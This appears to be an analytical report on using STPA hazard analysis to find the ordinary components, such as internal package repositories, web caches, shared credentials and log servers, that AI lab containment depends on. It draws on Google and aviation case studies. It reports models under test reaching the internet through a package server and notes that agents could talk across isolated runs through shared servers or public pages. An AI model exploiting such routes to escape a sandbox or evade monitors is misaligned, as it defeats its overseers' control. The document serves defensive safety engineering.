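# Using STPA hazard analysis to find which components enforce AI containment

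## Containment at an AI lab and the ordinary components it depends on

Containment at an AI lab means keeping a model's actions within the systems, networks and data that its operators intend it to reach. It depends partly on tools built for security, such as firewalls and access controls, and partly on ordinary components that engineers installed for convenience or speed, such as the internal server from which programs fetch software packages. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI reached the public internet through such a server, which gave labs reason to ask which other ordinary components their containment depends on.

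System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, might show which components enforce containment at an AI lab. The analyst draws a system as a set of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive, and then asks how each command could lead to harm. Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to AI labs.

### Why labs run models in sandboxes

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called a harness, treats some of that text as commands and carries them out, such as opening a file, running a program or requesting a web page. Training and testing both depend on the harness. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed, so a large training run produces far more commands than any staff could approve one by one.

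Labs therefore run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can execute and what it can affect outside them. Unfinished models need sandboxes most. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) notes that a model in development may not yet have completed the safety and alignment training that teaches it to keep to its developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise assigns sandbox containment to the research stage and close monitoring to the stage when staff begin using a model internally.

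Tests of dangerous capabilities remove a further layer of protection, the classifiers that come with commercial models. These are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the classifiers around its Claude models block requests such as developing malware and writing offensive exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). When a classifier blocks a request for an exploit, a tester can't tell whether the model could have written it. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can discover and exploit vulnerabilities, without its production classifiers in order to estimate maximal capability, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The *Incident Report* (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute describes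 "deliberately permissive conditions" for the same purpose, with some safety filters off and the open internet available. The institute wanted agents to have the tools that a real attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The reasoning is sound, but it makes containment depend heavily on the sandbox. OpenAI later found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the harness and standing instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. Cyber tests also put unusual strain on containment. Anthropic observes that they reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even a rare kind of escape has many chances to occur. Safeguards may also be missing outside tests. In *'We can't trust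 them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quoted the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

### The parts of a typical stack

Suppose a model has to draw a chart, but its sandbox lacks the software library it needs. The request to install that library involves most of the components that containment depends on.

Containment at an AI lab starts with a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated part of an operating system that other containers share. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, which generally provides stronger isolation but uses more memory and takes longer to start. OpenAI's technical report says that its research environment gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. Engineers set the network boundary separately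 from the container, so a program can reach far over the network while its container remains intact.

The network boundary consists largely of egress rules, which determine where traffic leaving an environment may go. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so each permitted destination requires an explicit exception. At OpenAI, the strictness of the rules varied with the workload, because some tasks needed web browsing or software packages and others needed neither.

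Programmers usually download libraries from public registries on the internet. A lab that wants to keep its sandboxes off the internet can instead run a package repository, an internal server that supplies the libraries. OpenAI hosted JFrog's Artifactory internally for this purpose and gave it internet access only to fetch packages, so the repository had a connection on each side of the boundary. A web cache is in a similar position because it fetches internet content for research workloads, under central rules about what they may have.

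Servers accept or refuse requests based on credentials such as passwords, access tokens and digital keys. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same repository credential. Sharing a credential is convenient, but operators cannot use it to tell which run made a request. Anthropic asks external testers to keep the model's API keys outside the sandbox, so the model cannot read them.

The last components are logs, which record what happened, and monitors, which search the logs for signs of trouble. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" for the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor can block some actions automatically. Otherwise it alerts on-call engineers, who must decide whether to stop a run. Containment then depends on what the responding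 engineer believes is happening and whether they have the authority to stop someone else's experiment.

### The public list of baseline controls

No lab publishes a full plan of its containment system. The most useful public inventory comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. To analyse a generic lab that uses AI coding agents internally, they compiled five groups of controls from risk reports, safety frameworks and blog posts, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Model weights, in the first row, are the numbers that make up a trained model.

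| Group | Controls in the baseline | Limits and figures in the public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights and sensitive resources | Caps on outgoing bandwidth, access that requires several people, hardware security keys, network segmentation, central detection of anomalies | Scope covers non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but neither nation states nor sophisticated insiders |
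| Monitoring of internal agents | Automated monitors that read the agent's reasoning and tool use, a filtering and summarising stage, human audit of a minority of cases | OpenAI: about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes. Anthropic: human review of roughly thirty summaries a week. Both acknowledge gaps |
| Human review and access | Manual review before agent-written code enters shared codebases, human approval for commands outside an approved list | AI-assisted review covers research code less consistently than infrastructure code |
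| Sandboxing | For at least some agents: lists of permitted websites, a limited set of internal tools, blocks on certain higher-risk actions | Documented cases of circumvention |
| Reporting and incident response | Channels for staff reports, central triage, follow-up investigation, some authority to pause or restrict a model | OpenAI: about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months. Anthropic: no evaluation of how well follow-up investigations catch misaligned models |

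This list combines reasonable modelling assumptions with controls that the labs describe, and Carlucci and colleagues do not suggest that every developer has every item. It is best read as what a well-informed outsider could expect to find at a leading lab in mid-2026.

Many of the entries address a danger other than a model getting out of its sandbox. In the generic lab, for instance, the bandwidth caps apply to employees' devices and make model weights slow to steal, because weights are very large files. A cap would do little about a test run that needs to send only a few short web requests. The list includes sandboxing as a single control and omits the servers that make a sandbox usable, such as a package repository or a web cache. The level of abstraction is deliberately high, because a diagram with every subcomponent would have been too dense to work with, but it leaves out the sort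 of component through which OpenAI's models reached the internet.

### Isolation from the outside and isolation between runs

"Containment" covers two properties that engineers have to secure separately. The first is that a run cannot reach the internet, or any internal system beyond those its operators intend. The second is that each run is isolated from the others. A lab may have thousands of copies of a model working on separate tasks, and OpenAI writes that in most training and evaluation settings its agents "are meant to remain isolated from one another." In a fraction of cases, the company deliberately lets agents delegate work to each other.

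Isolation between runs protects the validity of tests, because a score meant to measure one agent working alone means little if the agent had help. It also limits the damage when an agent finds a way around a restriction. The knowledge is lost when the run ends, unless the agent can leave a note where later runs will find it.

Much of this isolation exists without anyone enforcing it. In the generic lab that Carlucci and colleagues describe, each model instance has a bounded working memory, and information does not automatically persist from one session to the next. The existing channels, such as code changes, internal messages and edited files, carry text that monitors can read. But Anthropic concedes that "models will discover unmonitored channels", and in at least one research set-up, parallel agents share code and findings by design.

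A lab can block internet access without isolating its runs from each other. Two sandboxes with no route to the internet can still exchange messages if both can write to the same internal server. Internet access also tends to undermine isolation between runs, because two runs may be able to communicate through any public page they can both edit. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that the company would no longer allow frontier models online during training. That removes the public channels between runs but does not by itself remove the internal ones. In its account of the new environment, OpenAI describes tests in which its own models tried to get past the boundaries, and it lists novel paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks as separate findings.

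### What makes a control point hidden

A hidden control point is an ordinary component that containment depends on but nobody treats as a safety control. This is a working label, not an STPA term. A component qualifies if it has an everyday job, such as delivering packages, if a change in its behaviour can break one of the two kinds of isolation, alone or together with other changes, and if no safety requirement covers that behaviour and nobody checks whether it has changed.

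As a comparison, a nursery school beside a busy road has a garden gate with a child-proof latch, which the head teacher tests every morning. A thick hedge, planted by a previous owner for privacy, runs along the road. The hedge also keeps the children off the road, but nobody at the school thinks of it that way. A gardener trims it every winter, and one year he cuts it low enough for a child to climb over.

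The latch is a designated safeguard because the school installed it to keep children in and somebody looks after it. The hedge also keeps children in, but nobody looks after it for that purpose, so it is a hidden control point.

A single point of failure is a component that has no backup and whose breakdown is enough to stop a system from doing its job. The school's only boiler is a single point of failure because the school must close when it breaks. It isn't a hidden control point, because everybody knows the school depends on it and its failure doesn't let a child onto the road. The hedge would be a hidden control point without being a single point of failure if a deep ditch ran behind it, since a child would have to get past both and people still wouldn't recognize the hedge as a control.

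A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its makers did not intend. It is like a latch on a school gate that springs open when a child pushes it from below, which a new latch would fix. A low hedge around the school has no such flaw, but children can still climb over it. Similarly, even if a lab patches every known vulnerability in its package repository, the containment of its sandboxes will still depend on what the repository will fetch and for whom.

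These categories can overlap, and a package repository may belong to several at once. Engineers usually address a single point of failure by adding layers. OpenAI now recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for every security objective, and Anthropic has said that its evaluations had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. Extra layers help less than they appear to if two of them depend on the same unexamined server, and engineers can notice this shared dependency only if they know the server matters.

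The definition leaves some cases unclear. OpenAI reports that it chose internal package servers partly to reduce direct external access, so someone had the network boundary in mind. Whether the company treated the repository as a safety control depends on what it then required of the repository, which outsiders can judge only from what the company has published.

### Two meanings of "control"

In STPA, control means any constraint on a process. Carlucci and colleagues define a control action in their glossary as an instruction or constraint that a controller imposes on the process below it, such as the command to kill a running model or the approval of a code change. The constraint doesn't have to involve bad intentions. In this sense, the head teacher's rules and the latch both control the nursery children.

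A separate body of research, called "AI control", studies safeguards against a model that may be working against its operators. In a typical experiment, researchers give a model a hostile goal, such as sabotaging a code change, and test whether monitors catch it.

A component can therefore count as a control in STPA and still fail as one in AI control. For example, a rule that a repository fetches only from approved addresses is a control in STPA regardless of the model's goals, but an AI control researcher would ask whether the rule holds up against a capable model's attempts to get around it. Most hidden control points have probably never been examined this way, because nobody regarded them as safeguards.

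STPA may help here mainly because it defines control broadly. An analyst who asks what constrains a process, whether or not it is labeled a safety item, has a chance of finding the ordinary components that containment depends on. But those components must first be in the diagram, and an analyst who starts from a lab's own list of safeguards may never draw them. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes practices for managing risk during development as still taking shape, and says formal technical standards may come later, so labs cannot yet look up which components enforce containment. It is still an open question whether STPA can identify them before an incident reveals them.

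## How STPA models control and looks for hazards

### Accidents in which no component fails

STPA rests on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set it out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* because she thought new technology was changing what causes accidents. In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep its behaviour within the limits that safety requires. A broken part can cause this, but so can parts that all work as designed and interact badly. Older safety methods, such as fault trees, mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. Engineers who see accidents this way try to make each failure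 less likely or put a barrier between one failure and the next.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is a standard example from the method's main manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the lander's legs registered touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs, the sensors and the software had all met their specifications.

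*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses an accident that comes closer to the problem of hidden control points, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that began to react with the catalyst pellets inside. Gas formed and the pressure rose. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The reactor burst even though the protective devices worked as designed. Tests years earlier had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The plant's safety depended on a property of an ordinary material that nobody was checking.

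Whether "nothing failed" in such cases depends on what counts as failure. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) uses the phrase to mean that the sensors and other parts worked as specified. A critic could reply that the specification failed, and Leveson would probably agree. Her point is that a search for parts that might break will not find an error in the specification. The method's own developers chose these examples, so it is harder to tell from them how common such accidents are. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) attributes most modern launch accidents to design errors and other causes unrelated to component reliability.

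### The control loop

The basic unit of a STAMP model is a loop in which a controller (a person, program or organisation) sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about its state. For example, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room by receiving a temperature reading and calling for hot or cool air. Actuators are the devices that carry out commands, and sensors are the devices that take measurements.

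The controller also needs a picture of the process's state, which STPA calls its process model. This is a set of stored values in a program and a belief in a person. At Moerdijk, according to Leveson, the operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat when it was already too hot. Their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and everyone involved believed a runaway reaction was impossible. Adding heat was reasonable given that process model.

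Leveson and Thomas list four reasons a process model may differ from reality. The feedback may be wrong. The controller may misread or ignore correct feedback. The feedback may arrive late or not at all. Or the designers may never have provided any.

A command can also go wrong after it leaves the controller, even when every component works as designed. On one military aircraft, a maintenance worker set a mechanical lock to hold the bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. Meanwhile, people in the cockpit issued a command to close the door. When the worker released the lock hours later, the door closed in response to the old command and killed him.

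Most systems contain many control loops, and the analyst combines them in a control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. An aircraft's automation, for example, controls the physical systems below it and takes commands from the crew above. The arrows represent information and authority, so they need not match any physical wiring. An arrow from air traffic control to a pilot means only that there is a way to send instructions, and later steps examine how an instruction might get lost or how the pilot might disregard it. Similarly, if a diagram of an AI lab had an arrow labelled "block outbound traffic", the analyst would still need to investigate whether traffic is blocked.

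### The four steps, applied to an aircraft's brakes

STPA has four steps. The analyst identifies losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out the scenarios that could produce them. Leveson and Thomas apply all four steps to an airliner's brakes.

The analyst begins by asking the system's stakeholders which losses they find unacceptable, such as deaths, damage, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Hazards are limited to states that engineers can influence. The designers of a nuclear plant can control whether radioactive material is released but not the wind that spreads it, so the release is the hazard.

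A hazard must also describe the whole system, not a component. "Brake failure" is one possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from it will tend to overlook other reasons an aircraft might not stop. The handbook's hazard H-4 is "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", which could lead to injury or loss of life (L-1), damage to the aircraft (L-2) and dissatisfied customers (L-5). Leveson and Thomas divide H-4 into more specific hazards, including H-4.1, "Deceleration is insufficient upon landing, rejected takeoff, or during taxiing". A rejected takeoff is one the pilots abandon while still on the runway.

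The analyst derives a safety constraint by inverting a hazard, turning a statement of what might go wrong into one of what must hold. Inverting H-4.1 gives SC-6.1, "Deceleration must occur within TBD seconds of landing or rejected takeoff", which also sets a minimum rate of deceleration. "TBD" stands for a number the engineers will determine later. The constraint does not mention brakes because the analyst should not assume any particular solution at this stage.

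The analyst first considers the brakes in the second step, when asking what could enforce the constraint. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust both slow an aircraft, and the example focuses on the wheel brakes. The diagram has the flight crew at the top, then a computer called the brake system control unit (BSCU), then the brakes. The analyst gives each of them responsibilities that trace back to a constraint. The BSCU has to "Automatically engage brakes on landing or rejected takeoff", a function called Autobrake. The crew has to "Monitor braking and disable BSCU, manually brake in case of malfunction".

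The analyst derives the arrows from these responsibilities. For Autobrake to engage on landing, the BSCU's process model must include whether the aircraft has landed, so the BSCU needs feedback such as a signal from switches that detect weight on the wheels. To disable a faulty BSCU, the crew needs feedback about faults. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that must make a decision without the information it needs.

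In the third step, the analyst asks under what circumstances each control action would lead to a hazard. An action can be unsafe in four ways, and the table gives an example of each for Autobrake's Brake command, along with the constraint that Leveson and Thomas obtain by inverting it. The landing roll is the aircraft's run along the runway after touchdown.

| How the action is unsafe | Entry for Autobrake | Constraint after inversion |
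|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | UCA-1: "does not provide the Brake control action during landing roll", although the BSCU is armed | C-1: must brake during the landing roll when armed |
| Given when it causes a hazard | UCA-2: "provides Brake control action during a normal takeoff" | C-2: "must not provide Brake control action during a normal takeoff" |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: "provides the Brake control action too late" after touchdown | C-3: must brake "within TBD seconds after touchdown" |
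| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: "stops providing the Brake control action too early", before the aircraft has slowed to a set taxiing speed | C-4: must keep braking until the aircraft reaches that speed |

The context matters most in each entry, because an analyst can judge a brake command safe or unsafe only after adding a condition such as "during a normal takeoff". One category can also hold several entries. For example, UCA-5 covers a brake command that is too weak, and UCA-6 covers one that brakes unevenly and turns the aircraft.

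Existing safeguards do not remove an entry from the list. The crew can brake by hand if Autobrake does nothing, but UCA-1 stays, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the backup might not work either. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories, and an analyst may still miss a context in which a command would be dangerous.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes. For UCA-1, this means asking why an armed Autobrake would not brake during the landing roll. In one scenario, the BSCU's process model shows the aircraft as still in the air because no touchdown signal has arrived. (The handbook lists this scenario under UCA-2, but its wording matches UCA-1.) Leveson and Thomas insist that the analyst also ask why the signal is missing. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly. Filtering may delay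 the wheel-speed reading, or a crosswind landing may produce conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground. A sensor or switch may also have failed, which is the only one of these explanations that involves a broken component.

Something similar happened to a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

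A second group of scenarios covers commands that are correct but have no effect. In one, the BSCU sends the Brake command, but a wiring error stops it on the way. In another, the command arrives after someone has switched the brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an adversary could cause the same problems, for example by blocking the command or faking the wheel speed.

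STPA links each finding to the ones before it. The wet runway leads to UCA-1, UCA-1 to H-4.1, and H-4.1 to the loss of life. An engineer who later wants to change the touchdown signal can follow these links to see what depends on it.

The fourth step has the least structure, and Thomas has since revised it to divide scenarios into four classes. In the first, the controller receives adequate feedback but still acts unsafely. In the second, the feedback is inadequate. In the third, the controller acts safely, but the process receives something other than what the controller sent. In the fourth, the process receives the right command but still behaves unsafely. The analyst writes a broad scenario for each class, looks for a solution, and adds detail only if they find none. Thomas reports that over eight years, every project that tried this approach found scenarios that had previously been overlooked.

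### Where an ordinary component can enter

Thomas's classes correspond to places in the control loop, and an ordinary part of a lab's computing stack could occupy any of them.

Some components are controllers. A package repository that fetches only from approved sources is a controller, even if its owners think of it as storage. Other components carry commands. Leveson and Thomas note that the path a command takes may be a single actuator or a network of switches, routers and satellites. At a lab, an order to stop a run might pass through the software that schedules jobs. If the scheduler loses the order, the run continues while the engineer believes it has stopped.

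The feedback path includes anything that affects the information a controller has. A log server that drops entries is part of this path, and so is a shared credential, because it hides which run made a request even when the logs are complete. A component may also belong to the controlled process, as part of the environment in which a model acts. If a web cache starts to fetch a wider range of pages, the model can reach more of the internet even though no controller has issued a new command.

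A component may fit more than one of these descriptions, but which one the analyst chooses matters little. Leveson and Thomas note that an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will usually find the same scenario one step later. Leaving a component out is a more serious mistake than putting it in the wrong place.

Constraints that involve no command are harder to place in the control structure. Leveson and Thomas distinguish active controls, which must detect a problem and respond to it, from passive controls, which work without any such response. A boiler plug that melts when the water runs low, letting steam escape, is a passive control, as are the nursery's hedge and the absence of a cable between two networks. STAMP counts all of these as controls, but the control structure consists mainly of commands and feedback, so an absent cable has no arrow in the diagram. An analyst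 might still reach it in the fourth step by asking how the process could misbehave when every command is correct, though the diagram alone would not prompt that question.

### The level of detail

STPA can assess a component only if the analyst's diagram is detailed enough to show it. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with much less detail. In their example of a remotely piloted drone, a command travels from a button through an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite to a receiver on the drone. The first diagram shows only a pilot who can send commands to a drone. This lets engineers begin before they have chosen any hardware and keeps the diagram readable, but it leaves out the network switch, which is the sort of component that could be a hidden control point.

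The analyst is supposed to restore the detail while refining the diagram. A later chapter of the handbook refines the braking analysis to show individual hydraulic valves and adds a new constraint. The hydraulic controller must not open one particular shutoff valve during a fault that requires alternate braking, because doing so would disable both normal and alternate braking. An analyst could not have written that constraint from a diagram that showed the wheel brakes as a single box, because the aircraft would appear to have two independent ways to brake.

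No rule sets how detailed the control structure should be. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls for "an appropriate level of abstraction", while *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to AI, calls for modeling the control structure fully. Neither instruction would tell an analyst at a lab whether to model the package repository as a separate component.

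### Why STPA should reveal hidden control points

Leveson did not design STPA to find hidden control points, but the way it works gives some reason to expect that it would. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Containment consists of constraints on what a model can reach, and something in the lab's systems enforces each of them.
2. STPA starts from a hazard and asks what enforces the constraint against it, so a component can belong in the analysis whatever its official purpose.
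3. The analyst draws the control structure in enough detail for ordinary components to be visible. (This is the premise that later evidence tests.)
4. For each component in the structure, the analyst works out how it could break the constraint, including by working exactly as designed.
5. Therefore a finished analysis links every component that enforces containment to the hazard it prevents. The hidden control points are the components that have such a link but that the lab does not look after as safeguards.

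The premise that something enforces each constraint almost follows from the definition of containment. The premise that a component's official purpose does not matter is also fairly safe, because STPA defines control broadly. However, an STPA analysis may miss passive controls, because they have no arrow in the control structure diagram.

Whether the analyst can work out how each component could break the constraint depends on who takes part in the analysis. Leveson and Thomas warn that their guide to possible causes is "almost surely incomplete" and should not serve as a checklist. Thomas adds that the analyst may have to ask "why?" and rely on experts on the system for the answers. An STPA team at a lab would therefore need the engineers who run the package repository and the network, as well as safety staff.

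The premise about the level of detail is the most doubtful, and also the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a published diagram shows the component through which a model got out. The premise seems to make the argument circular, because if an analyst draws the package repository only because she already suspects that it matters, she has learned nothing from STPA. A defender of the method can answer that an analyst can add detail without already suspecting a component. She asks the network engineers how traffic could leave a sandbox despite a rule against it, and one of them might mention a server connected to both the sandbox and the outside network.

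That answer works only if the analyst keeps asking. Under Thomas's procedure, she adds detail when she has not found a solution at the level above. Suppose she writes that the sandbox must block internet access, and everyone agrees that it does. She then has a solution and no reason to ask what else the sandbox is connected to.

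## What STPA has found in other industries and in large computing systems

Google has applied STPA to its own software since 2020. Its engineers' accounts are the closest published evidence of how well the method works on systems like an AI lab's internal servers, automated controllers and shared data. Analysts in other industries have applied STPA to rockets, aircraft, cars and factories. Most of these cases concern accidents and outages, so they bear on containment only by analogy. But each can show whether STPA revealed that safety depended on a component nobody had thought relevant to it.

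### Google's pilot

Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, the MIT researcher who co-wrote the STPA handbook, described Google's STPA pilot in *STPA at Google* (2021). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises the result. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects. Falzone and Thomas judged that the same analysis, done in advance, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

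Mylius cites the pilot to show that STPA can produce useful results early without a huge investment. If the judgement is right, the effort was small relative to the benefit, since a major outage at Google can affect many people. But the engineers matched their findings to incidents that had already happened. Mylius quotes the sentence again as "at least 4 other major incidents", and the word "other" suggests that the work started from an outage the engineers already knew about. He names neither the service nor the defects, so the pilot is better evidence of how much effort STPA takes than of the kind of component it finds.

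### A wrong measurement in the quota system

Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, also of Google, gave a fuller example in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published in December 2024 by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running.

Google sets quotas on the computing resources some of its internal services may use. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's usage and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota allows. In STPA's terms, the rightsizer is a controller, lowering a quota is its control action, and the usage figure is its feedback. Lowering a quota is unsafe if it leaves a service with less than it needs.

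The analysts then asked what could lead the rightsizer to make such a cut, and one scenario quickly stood out. The usage figure came from a complicated calculation that drew on several data collectors. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would cut the quota to match, as designed. Engineers had paid close attention to how the rightsizer adjusted quotas, but they understood less well where its usage figures came from.

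This happened in 2021, when the rightsizer received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it did not notify anyone that it was pending. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage, gives the delay as 30 days, and adds that no engineer was watching the signs of the coming change.

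This is the published case that most resembles a hidden control point. The data collectors did the routine job of measuring usage, but a critical service could keep running only while their measurements were roughly right. Engineers had given less attention to that dependence than to the quota algorithm. According to the USENIX article, some of the remedies were also in parts of the system that had previously seemed unrelated. A lab might depend in a similar way on the server that stores its logs if a monitor uses those logs to decide whether to stop a run.

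Google's engineers knew about the waiting period, having added it as a safeguard, but it failed because it could work only if a person learned of the pending change.

It is harder to say whether STPA predicted the outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe the analysis before the outage but do not say when the analysis was done. If the analysts already knew about the outage, it is unsurprising that this scenario stood out. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that STPA has since anticipated similar problems in many other Google systems, but they describe those cases in less detail.

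### A road-closure system that nobody had built yet

Theo Klein, a reliability engineer on Google Maps, analyzed a system that existed only as a design, so hindsight about a known outage could not have influenced his analysis. The system was to receive lists of closed roads and add the closures to Google Maps. Reviewers had approved the design. Klein described the analysis in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a 2025 podcast.

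Whenever a new list arrived, a program would compare it with the previous one and send only the differences to Google Maps. Suppose the second list includes a new closure on 25th Street. The program sends the closure to Google Maps, but the request and every retry fail. The third list still includes 25th Street, so the program finds no difference from the second list and sends nothing. Google Maps continues to show the street as open and may send drivers into a parade.

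The design treated the previous list as a record of what was on the map. In STPA's terms, the program had a wrong process model and received no feedback that could correct it. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, summarize the case as "No component failed." That is slightly too strong, because a request did fail. But failed requests are routine in a large network, and the design turned a brief failure into a lasting error. In the revised diagram, the program receives feedback on which closures are actually on the map.

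Klein first asked the developers for an hour and a half, and in that time they found three gaps. They wanted to continue, and in the end five engineers spent a total of about 27 hours and found seven design flaws. That total includes the fixes, which took little work because the engineers only had to rewrite a design document. Klein estimates that they had examined about a fifth of the control structure.

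The case is good evidence that STPA can expose a false assumption that reviewers have missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA can find hidden control points, because the stored list was central to a small design and the analysts knew from the start that it was part of the system. Klein and colleagues also present the missing closure as an incident that STPA prevented, although a test before launch might have caught the same flaw.

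### How much of a system Google's analysts draw

Holthaus writes that a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. One from a real analysis had only four, and it still showed that a controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions. He contrasts these with dataflow diagrams, which software engineers use to show how data moves between programs. His example has 33 boxes, and he calls it simple by Google's standards. The USENIX article describes dataflow diagrams with more than 100 nodes as overwhelming, because an engineer can't tell where to start looking for flaws.

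A lab's package repository would probably appear in a dataflow diagram, since software packages pass through it. But a control structure with a dozen boxes could easily include it in a box labelled "sandbox" and not show it separately.

The later steps of STPA can restore the detail when the diagram has an arrow for the analysts to ask about. Holthaus says that STPA narrows the search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, because the scenarios lead the analyst to the places where the software makes unsafe decisions. The quota case supports him, since the analysts reached the data collectors by asking where the usage figure came from. The diagram had an arrow for that figure because the rightsizer plainly needed to know how much each service was using. A route out of a sandbox through a package repository may not correspond to any arrow, since no controller needs that route to do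 its job.

Klein says that Google's teams also usually stop after about 20% of an STPA because they have found so many problems by then. They rank the problems partly by how many ways each could arise and, more importantly, by how much it would cost to prevent. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at Google, says this departs from MIT's approach, which he associates with nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to solve every problem.

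Stopping the analysis early makes sense if the aim is fewer outages, because each flaw that engineers fix helps. It is riskier for containment, because a model can escape by a single route. Analysts who examine a fifth of a system will also probably start with the parts they already consider important, so hidden control points are more likely to be in the rest.

The method also takes time to learn. Holthaus found that teaching engineers to choose the right level of abstraction was a major challenge in a two-day workshop. About half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop came. Most of those who have attended have not gone on to try STPA on their own systems. Google plans to have teams start the analysis and an STPA expert join them later. A lab would probably need such an expert too.

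### The same model after an incident

Google's engineers also use Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which applies the same kind of control structure to an accident that has already happened. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compares CAST with an ordinary review of one incident's causes, so readers can see what the control structure adds.

After Google Maps imported city names from the US census, some cities appeared with the census label "(balance)" after their names. The ordinary review found two causes. The data-checking tool could not detect wrong city names, and the import policy did not specify which states the reviewers should sample. The reviewers had missed the six states with misnamed cities.

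The next step in the CAST analysis was to find out why the team responsible for the policy had not changed it. Earlier datasets had been uniform, so checking a few states had been enough, and the team had never before imported city names from the census. The team believed the existing policy would detect any problem. Like the old catalyst tests at Moerdijk, the policy relied on a condition that no longer held.

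CAST gave a better explanation, and probably a more useful one, because a team that understands why it trusted a policy can look for other policies it trusts for the same reason. But CAST did not discover the component, since the ordinary review had already identified the sampling policy after the incident drew attention to it.

### Rockets and molten steel

The industrial studies are further from computing, and neither of the two described here reveals a forgotten component. Rising and Leveson applied STPA to a hypothetical small two-stage rocket, including its launch safety system and upper-stage propulsion. They derived detailed safety requirements for the design, which shows that the method can handle a complicated machine. Nobody had built the rocket, so there was no existing team whose oversights the analysis could expose.

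Their study gives a better reason to start early. They cite an estimate that engineers make 70% to 80% of safety-related design decisions while a project is still a concept. STPA can begin at that stage, when changes take little work, as they did for Google's road-closure system. An AI lab is in a worse position because its clusters and repositories already exist and engineers keep changing them.

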